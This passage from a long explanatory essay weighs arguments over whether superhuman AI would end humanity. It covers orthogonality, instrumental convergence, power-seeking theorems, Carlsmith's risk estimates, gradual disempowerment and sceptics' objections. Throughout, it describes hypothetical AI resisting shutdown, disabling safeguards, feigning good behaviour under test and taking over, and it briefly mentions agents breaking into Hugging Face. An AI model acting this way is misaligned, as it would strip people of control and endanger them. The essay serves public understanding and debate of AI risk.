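More recently, the science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026) that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting the long history of stories about intelligent machines. In his account, the companies present their engineers as geniuses whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and imply that AI is so dangerous precisely because such geniuses made it. They also treat technical progress as a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball objects to this framing more than to any particular estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

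Part of this is plausible. A company that says its product might become powerful enough to end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. In the British survey, people of all ages already thought that technology would develop whatever anyone did, and 62% disagreed that they could influence what happened to AI. They would be receptive to the claim that superintelligence is coming anyway. However, the survey took place years before ChatGPT, so today's AI companies can hardly be the only source of this sense of powerlessness.

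They did not create the story either. Ball himself mentions the older fiction, as well as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about AI from universities. Many of the people inside the industry who warn about AI have also acted against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. The employees who signed the letter of July 2026 wanted the government to slow down their own industry, which would be a strange request if the warnings were advertising.

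This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are a lie, but a weaker one to Ball, who writes that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth. People can give up money for a belief that their colleagues and employers have talked them into. Requests for regulation are also ambiguous, since strict rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors. A request to slow down the most advanced models is harder to explain this way, because it would hurt the leading companies most.

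From the outside, sincere belief in a myth would look the same as sincere belief in a real danger. One way to test Ball's explanation is to check whether specialists with no ties to the companies are less worried. The AI Impacts surveys are some evidence against it, because about half of the respondents to the latest one put the risk at 10% or more, even though the leading companies are probably under-represented among them. But academics read the same news as everyone else, so they may not be as independent as they seem.

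### Earlier predictions of the end

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the world would soon end. All were wrong, and most were religious. Predictions about technology make a better comparison, and three of them turned out quite differently.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and kill everything on Earth. His colleagues calculated how much energy the burning air would lose and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. The first test, in July 1945, proved them right. Unlike people who forecast extinction by AI, the physicists had a good theory they could use to check the idea.

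Ten years after that test, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Spiegel places the fear of nuclear energy in a long history of existential fears about new technologies, including the steam engine. But the 1955 warning was conditional on a war that has not happened, perhaps partly because people were frightened enough to avoid it. The warning therefore counts as neither a failed prophecy nor a successful one.

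Yudkowsky's early dated forecasts failed. According to Truthdig, he predicted that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. He also expected his own team to build a superintelligence by about the same year. These misses are a good reason to distrust any date he gives now, but not much of a reason to reject his argument. Even the Truthdig essay, which mocks his record, agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably annihilate everyone. He and Soares now predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. Like the prediction about hydrogen bombs, this one is conditional, and nobody can test it safely.

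## The case that superhuman AI would end humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction rests on an argument that several people developed over about sixty years. Its first premise is that people will build machines far more capable than themselves. Such a machine could have almost any goal, and current training methods will not reliably give it the one its makers intended. Whatever its goal, the machine can pursue it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. People also use those resources and might switch the machine off. A machine that gives no weight to their welfare therefore has a reason to get rid of them, and will succeed if it is capable enough.

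### How the argument developed

The first step is I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". People who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The rest of the argument works even if AI systems become more capable slowly. A rapid rise would mainly leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

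Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If this is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, and it might come to understand why people prefer to win without changing its goal.

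The thesis only concerns what is possible, and people choose what they build, so the argument also needs a reason to think that real training will produce bad goals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train an AI system instead of writing its rules, so they do not know what it has come to want, in the sense of what it reliably acts to bring about. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who reproduced. A taste for sugar helped them do so because sugar was a good source of energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar and provide almost no energy. An AI system trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that went along with helpfulness during training but no longer does once the system is powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures, but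 that nobody may survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

Evolution is a poor stand-in for a careful engineer, though, because it could not inspect its results or test people in unusual situations. Dog breeders could do both, and the dogs they bred are mostly friendly. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers it a fair point that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that, unlike a dog, a machine clever enough to recognise a test could behave well until it no longer had to.

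The last step is instrumental convergence. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom later made a similar list. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and it would stop calculating them if somebody switched it off or gave it a new goal. So although its goal has nothing to do with people, it has a reason to take their computers and stop them from switching it off.

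Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedges most of his claims, unlike Yudkowsky, and never sets out a careful argument for this one.

### Indifference, not hatred

The argument does not depend on the AI hating people. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that nearly all serious accounts of the danger reject the film plot in which robots turn malevolent. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Carlsmith thinks the danger exists even if the AI has no use for those atoms, since it is enough that people threaten its goals or compete with it for power and resources.

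*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell of how a good goal could lead to atrocity. Someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because this is the quickest way to run the drug trials. It harms people because nobody told it to weigh their suffering against speed. Critics reply that even this example projects human single-mindedness onto machines, but unlike the stories by Shelley and Čapek, it does not depend on spite, pride or a wish for revenge.

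### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of the argument mathematically. They study agents that move between a finite number of situations, called states. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

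Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, in which case it stays off for ever, or stay on and settle permanently in the library or the garden. It cares only about where it ends up. Give the three outcomes the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
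| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, whichever three different numbers are used. Two of the three outcomes require the robot to stay on, so the best outcome is usually one of those two, even though the robot places no value on survival itself. With ten rooms to choose from, switching off would be best in only one case in eleven.

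Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, then at least as many reorderings of any reward function favour the first action as the second. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Even if the rewards are unrelated to the usual score, most ways of assigning them make it best not to die straight away, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes.

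They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot has a power of 1/2 when it is off, because it can get only one reward, which is 1/2 on average. When it is on, its power is 2/3, because it can choose the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

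But more power is not always worth having. In one environment in the paper, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet moving to the less powerful position is best in two-thirds of cases. Gaining the extra power requires a detour, which wastes time if the agent already knows it wants something closer.

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The results apply to optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The researchers conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

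### Does the theorem apply to real AI?

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for doom needs the third claim, which the theorem does not establish. In the robot example, staying on is usually better, but the robot never hurts anyone.

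He also objects that a real agent has one reward function and does not act on reorderings of it. If engineers successfully give the robot 3 for being off, it will let them switch it off, and the four rows in which it stays on have no effect on what it does. Those rows would matter if the engineers could easily have set the rewards in one of them by accident. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

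Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If the robot had ten such states instead of one, Dreamland would be best in ten cases out of twelve. Either most agents would then go to Dreamland, which would easily solve the problem, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same. In the second case, counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do, and the original result is much less convincing too. The best reply is probably that the outcomes a powerful agent can reach in the real world differ in ways it might care about. But this reply needs assumptions about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

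Gallow grants the argument's premise of random desires and still finds little support for doom. He imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. This fits the robot example, where "off" beats "library" in exactly half of the rows, and staying on has an advantage only because it leads to a further choice. When Sia faces a series of choices, Gallow finds the same bias towards keeping more choices for later, and also a bias towards preserving her desires. She also tends to prefer acts whose consequences are more predictable.

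He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. If Sia improved her own mind, she might find the future harder to predict, since she would not know what her more intelligent self would choose. She may also care about how she spends her time. If she loves calculating π, she might not want to stop to turn humanity into computers. And if her goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world would delay her. Other philosophers doubt even the bias towards preserving desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to keep their goals.

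Defenders of the theorem have best answered the objection that real systems are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many agents whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as their goal. Suppose the robot picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 2. In the two rows where "off" is worth 1, it always stays on. In the other four, it is equally likely to stay on or switch off. Over all six rows it stays on two-thirds of the time, as often as a robot that always picks the best outcome.

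*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes on to predict that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward from their training. But they may not optimise it. Training uses reward to shape a system, but the system need not adopt reward as its goal, just as a former pupil need not spend her life trying to get good marks. Turner has since conceded part of this, and now thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent uses in its own planning, not about the reward its trainers used.

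So the danger depends largely on how far a system's actual goals are from the intended ones. Thorstad points out that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. He also told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than Russell's imaginary machine. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably also have explained why breaking in was wrong.

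### Multiplying six probabilities

Carlsmith tried to put a number on the danger without assuming an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine. His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

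| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that would not | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
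| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. People could survive one, so his 5% is not a probability of extinction. The estimate also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves.

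In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, giving only the new total. Changing just two premises can have that much effect:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such systems are certain to be affordable, and so are strong incentives to build them | 9.9% |
| 80% for the difficulty of building safe systems, and 80% for the damage growing into a permanent loss of power | 20.6% |
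| 10% for each of those two | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's probabilities of 65% and 80% for his first two premises are hard to defend now that companies sell AI agents and compete to improve them. Raising both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged almost doubles his original total. It is much harder to judge how difficult safe systems are to build, and whether a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to a permanent loss of human power. Optimists and pessimists could easily differ by a factor of eight on each. Carlsmith found that his low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

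Splitting an argument for disaster into many premises can make the disaster look too unlikely. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can give six premises together no more than 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but both depend entirely on whether engineers can detect deception. The chance of both is 50%, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives 25%.

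The same mistake can make a disaster look too likely. If an early accident frightens governments into acting, the later steps become less likely than they seemed when considered separately. Carlsmith tried to allow for such warnings when he gave the trillion-dollar premise a probability of only 65%. He also suspects that very specific stories about the future are usually wrong, and admits that most of the people he discusses AI with already share his concern.

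The estimated risk depends a lot on which outcome is treated as needing an explanation. Cappelen and colleagues list four safeguards and count humanity as destroyed if all of them fail, while Carlsmith lists six things that must happen before the worst outcome occurs. Someone with no idea how likely any of these steps is, who gave each a 50% chance, would put the risk at 6.25% using the first list and 1.6% using the second.

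### What happened to other species

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who expect AI to end humanity often point to what humans did to other animals. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. Sailors killed some of the birds, and the rats and pigs that came with the ships ate their eggs. Nobody hated dodos or planned to exterminate them. The dodo's extinction is good evidence that a more capable species can wipe out a less capable one by accident, even without a leader or a common goal.

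Human dominance over other animals is weaker evidence that greater intelligence leads to extinction. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human dominance also required language, culture and technology built up over thousands of years, though an AI system could start with much of that. And many animals have survived alongside humans, including rats, which do very well in cities. Chimpanzees are disempowered, because their future depends largely on what people decide to do with their forests, but they are not extinct.

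A more important difference is that chimpanzees had no say in what our ancestors would want, whereas people choose how to train an AI system, test it and decide whether to release it. Humans also never depended on dodos the way AI systems now depend on people, who run the power stations that supply them. On the other hand, humans need breathable air and drinkable water just as other animals do, which has given us some reason to look after both, and a machine might not have that reason.

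People also spend a lot of money saving pandas because they like them. The weaker species' fate depends on what the stronger one values, so we cannot use the comparison to predict what a superintelligence would do unless we already know what it would want.

### Losing power without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route to this outcome that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will follow orders. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems can do all this better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

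People could lose their influence over companies and governments through steps that each make sense to whoever takes them. A company might let AI systems make its decisions because rivals that do so are winning. If the government then gets most of its revenue from such companies instead of from taxes on wages, it will worry more about losing them than about annoying voters. The companies might use their money to influence the law, while AI-written news persuades people that the results are good for them. Countries that live off oil are a partial precedent, since their governments do not depend on taxing citizens and have often felt free to ignore them.

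Most of Thorstad's and Gallow's objections do not affect this argument, because it makes no claim about what AI systems want. Aligning each system to do exactly what its owner asks would not be enough, because the owners are competing and any of them would lose out by stopping. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already listed economic displacement and human enfeeblement among the social conditions that could make AI more dangerous. They also argued that AI might cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Krueger co-wrote both papers.

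This route leads most directly to disempowerment. Extinction would require something more, such as AI-run companies outbidding people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to eat, with no government stepping in. Laws and property rights might prevent this, as they now protect the pensions and savings of retired people, who do little paid work. But retired people also vote, and many of them have children who expect to retire one day. If the argument is right, this kind of influence will weaken just when everybody comes to depend on it.

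A slow process gives people time to notice and respond, but Carlsmith, writing about AI systems that do seek power, doubts that noticing is always enough. He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet climate change was still getting worse when he published his report in 2021.

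## The case that the fear projects human traits onto machines

Many sceptics say that people who expect extinction attribute to machines an ambition that only animals have. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Pinker (2015) accuses people who predict an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, history's murderous despots are a product of natural selection in one species of primate, and machines need not develop the same way. He finds it telling that so few people who predict AI's future expect it to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocent people or rule over everyone.

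In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Among our ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and so have more offspring, which is why we tend to associate it with ambition. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a drive to dominate.

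LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

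Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain why only the males fight. But the males also compete for something that not all of them can have. A machine without testosterone could similarly compete with people if its task required electricity, land or computers that they were using.

### Goals without ambition

The people Pinker criticises mostly agree with him that being intelligent does not by itself give a system goals. This view is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, one of the premises of the argument that AI will cause human extinction. They disagree with him about what follows from it. Pinker asks why an AI system would want to disable its safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it has a reason to disable them whenever they prevent it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is.

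The same applies to survival. An animal with a survival instinct struggles even when it has nothing left to live for. A machine without that instinct might let people switch it off once it had finished its task, but until then it could have a reason to stop them. LeCun and Zador give a good reason to doubt that machines have the instinct, but not to doubt that a machine could want to stay on until its task is done. Gallow's objection that survival may be useful for fewer goals than people assume is more relevant, because it is about what helps a machine reach its goals.

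Pinker does discuss a machine that pursues one goal, such as obtaining energy, at the expense of human safety. He answers that engineers will have time to prevent this. He expects them to build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors, and to learn from each version before they make the next. This argument depends on how fast AI improves, not on whether people project human traits onto machines. In 2015 Pinker called that progress "hype-defyingly slow", a description that no longer fits. Engineers may still be able to learn from each version, but they have less time to do it. The guard on a table saw also works partly because the saw cannot look for a way around it, whereas an AI might.

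LeCun's optimism also seems to depend on his forecasts about AI, as well as his argument about animals. *Why They Disagree* compares his comments on a podcast with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic computer scientist, on another episode. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with defences improving alongside the threats, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. Among the podcast's guests generally, disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Someone could therefore accept everything LeCun and Zador wrote about primates and still agree with Yampolskiy.

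### Kindness can be a projection too

Yudkowsky warned against anthropomorphism years before Pinker wrote his essay. In a draft of a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people predict each other's behaviour by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. He expects this to work badly for AI, since two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

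People may project human traits onto machines without noticing. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, in which participants read stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When participants answered questions or retold the stories, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limitations, such as being in only one place at a time. A group that read the same stories about God did this even more, despite having said that God had no such limits.

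If evolution gave us ambition, it also gave us sympathy, loyalty and shame, and a machine that did not evolve might have none of these. Natural selection produced the peaceful female elephants as well as the males that fight, so the females are no better as a model for AI. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom made a similar point in the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that members of an intelligent social species might care about their group or reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things.

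Few sceptics claim that machines are bound to be kind. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". That does not make them automatically dangerous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from claiming that hostile AI is possible to claiming that it is likely, without noticing that the second claim needs further evidence. The fact that kindness may be a projection is not evidence that hostile AI is likely.

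Yudkowsky and Soares also reject projections that would help their own case. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the idea that AI systems will turn on us because we made them work without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a mistake, because a machine can be intelligent without the brain circuits that make people vengeful. They also reject the opposite picture, in which a mindless machine destroys humanity while carrying out its task, without realising that people wanted something else. They argue that a machine good enough at predicting the world would know what people wanted, and they fear that it would not care.

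### Which fears the objection answers

| What people fear | Does the charge of projection answer it? |
|---|---|
| Machines hate us or want revenge | Yes, unless they have picked up such behaviour from people |
| Machines want to rule because they are clever | Yes |
| Machines cling to life as animals do | Yes, but they may still protect themselves in order to achieve something else |
| Machines have some other goal, and people are in the way | No |
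| People use AI to kill or to seize power | No, because the people really do have the ambition |
| Institutions no longer need people and stop looking after them | No, because this does not depend on what machines want |

Films tend to show the fears in the first three rows, while most researchers who worry about extinction have the others in mind. Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films instead of what researchers have written. LeCun and Zador do begin with two films, *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew. But HAL kills people who plan to disconnect it and who, it believes, endanger its mission. That fear arguably belongs in the fourth row, and Eden counts *2001* among the subtler and more rational stories about AI.

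The objection may still be a good answer to much of the public, but no poll has asked people who expect extinction whether they imagine a machine that hates them or one that merely finds them inconvenient. It does not address the concern of the many Americans who told Quinnipiac that they worry more about humans using AI to do harm. LeCun and Zador themselves think that people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon. Pinker argues separately that a villain who wanted to cause mass destruction would need to be a brilliant inventor, recruit a loyal and competent team, and avoid detection, and that each requirement makes success less likely. This is reasonable, though the villain would need a smaller team if AI systems could do most of the work.

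### Two kinds of intelligence

Pinker thinks that people who fear AI imagine a machine too much like a human. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that they leave out a human ability, since the machine they imagine is clever enough to take over the world but never considers whether it should.

The two philosophers reduce the standard case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind humans have but more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. An argument fails if a word changes meaning partway through,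 as in "Feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so there are no dark feathers."

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, a machine that far exceeds us in every kind of thinking should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, since people can. It is then no longer obvious that every possible goal is open to it.

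Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo play the board game Go better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they take nothing beyond the board into account. To be dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the wider world. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version called AlphaGo+++. According to the standard argument, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but it could not work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it should have the first kind of thought and not the second.

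The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the thought that the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would help it reject the idea. AlphaGo+++ could likewise consider whether some things matter more than winning, but it would conclude that nothing does, because its only standard for what matters is what helps it win.

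Häggström also explains why such a machine would probably keep its goal after thinking about it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, because that is all it values at that point, and its current goal would nearly always come out ahead. He allows for strange exceptions, in which a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted the new goal, and offer to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

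This reply assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes his reasoning slightly circular. The reply also fits an imaginary paperclip maximiser better than a system that has picked up many conflicting tendencies in training. Such a system would be more like a person, who has to settle conflicts between goals without one master goal to decide them. Reflecting on these conflicts might or might not make it kinder.

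A simpler repair, which may work better, is to drop the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The case for extinction needs only the claim that some systems capable of taking control could keep a goal that conflicts with human survival. "Intelligence" can then mean general intelligence throughout the argument, including the ability to think about ethics. Many intelligent people have thought about ethics and still behaved terribly, so this ability does not guarantee good behaviour. This version is weaker than the original because it establishes only that there is a risk, not how large it is. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that instrumental AI could do very significant damage without being a superintelligence.

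### Could a machine discover that killing is wrong?

Müller and Cannon's objection would be much stronger if a sufficiently intelligent machine were bound to discover morality and act on it. Häggström lists three things that would have to be true:

- There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any such agent that has learned them will act on them.

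Philosophers disagree about all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but accepts that the argument for existential risk fails if they are. Suppose someone gives each a 50% chance, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 12.5%. If that would make humanity safe, and the risk would otherwise be 10%, the overall risk is

10% × (1 − 0.125) = 8.75%.

To reduce the risk to 1%, the person would have to be 90% sure that all three were true together. Even then, humanity might not be safe, because the morally best outcome might not include us. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered, as some utilitarians believe, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that felt more of it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that position.

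Other possibilities lie between a machine that keeps almost any goal and one that always discovers morality. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that reflection might lead machines towards one of a few stable goals, depending on where they start. Engineers would then not have to specify the final goal exactly, but only start the machine close enough to a good one, much as a ball released on the right slope rolls into the intended valley.

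### Does it matter where the fear came from?

Other critics argue that people fear extinction because of films, religious stories or unease about lifelike robots, and therefore have no good reason to expect it. These critics say little about what machines will do.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is not evidence about molecules, but chemists tested the structure rather than rejecting it because of its origin.

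The origin of a belief does matter when the belief has no other support. Someone who relies on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has no good reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, because the thermometer would give the same reading in a freezer. The room might still be at 20 degrees, and a second thermometer could show that it is. A debunking argument claims that the believer is like the stuck thermometer and would hold the belief whether or not it was true.

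Probability theory gives an exact version of this. If people's fear is the only evidence, then

odds after = odds before × P(people are afraid, if the danger is real) / P(people are afraid, if it is not).

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 9. If people would be just as afraid whether or not the danger is real, their fear is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 10%. If they are 90% likely to be afraid when the danger is real and 60% likely when it is not, their fear multiplies the odds by 1.5, which makes them 1 to 6, or about 14%. A completely successful debunking argument therefore cancels any increase that came from hearing that other people are worried. It doesn't lower the probability below 10%, because an unreliable fear is not evidence of safety.

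The argument is most plausible when applied to members of the public who have never studied the subject and could not say how AI would kill everyone, though it is uncertain how many of them got the idea from films. It is much less effective against specialists who give detailed reasons, because a critic would have to show that those reasons are bad, and then it would no longer matter where the belief came from.

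Biases can still affect specialists when they have to guess. Carlsmith's argument is fairly easy to check, but nobody can check his six probabilities in the same way. A person who has dreaded AI since childhood might follow the same argument and choose higher numbers at each step without realising why. Bias is therefore a better reason to doubt someone's p(doom) than to doubt their argument.

Yudkowsky himself uses a debunking argument against people who project human traits. His example is old magazine covers that show a giant insect from space carrying off a beautiful woman. If asked why an insect would want her, the artist might reply that advanced aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. Yudkowsky points out that an insect that liked hard shells would have no wish to change. He adds that if the artist's belief began as a projection, later reasoning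 will not change where it came from.

Yudkowsky is right to be suspicious of people who start with a conclusion and then look for reasons, since they can usually find some. But the artist's reply fails because it is a bad argument, and it would be just as bad if someone had thought of it before seeing the picture. If a first impression based on projecting human traits discredited every later argument, Yudkowsky would also have to dismiss anyone who came to agree with him after being frightened by a film.

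### Debunking the optimists

The same argument can be made against people who think humanity is safe. LeCun worked for a company that was developing AI when he wrote that nobody should fear it, and a critic could say that he would have believed this whether or not it was true. That would be a poor reason to reject what he and Zador wrote about elephants, just as working for an organisation that raises money to reduce AI risk would be a poor reason to reject a pessimist's argument.

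Pessimists do make such accusations. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that their survey of sceptics' arguments will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", although they later write that they cannot in good faith say whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people struggle to believe in a disaster when the authorities insist it cannot happen. Their examples include the *Titanic* and Chernobyl, according to *AI Ethics*, an article from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas.

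These examples are memorable because the disasters happened. Many other people have ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong, but those cases get little attention. To show that people generally underestimate danger, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to count the false alarms as well.

If debunking arguments succeeded against both sides, nobody could rely on their own confidence or anyone else's. People would have to return to the arguments about the risk itself, and until they had weighed those, they would have no more reason to assume that humanity is safe than that it is doomed.

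### Earlier predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it is still here. Many sceptics infer that the prediction about AI will fail too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. If something has happened s times in n attempts, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

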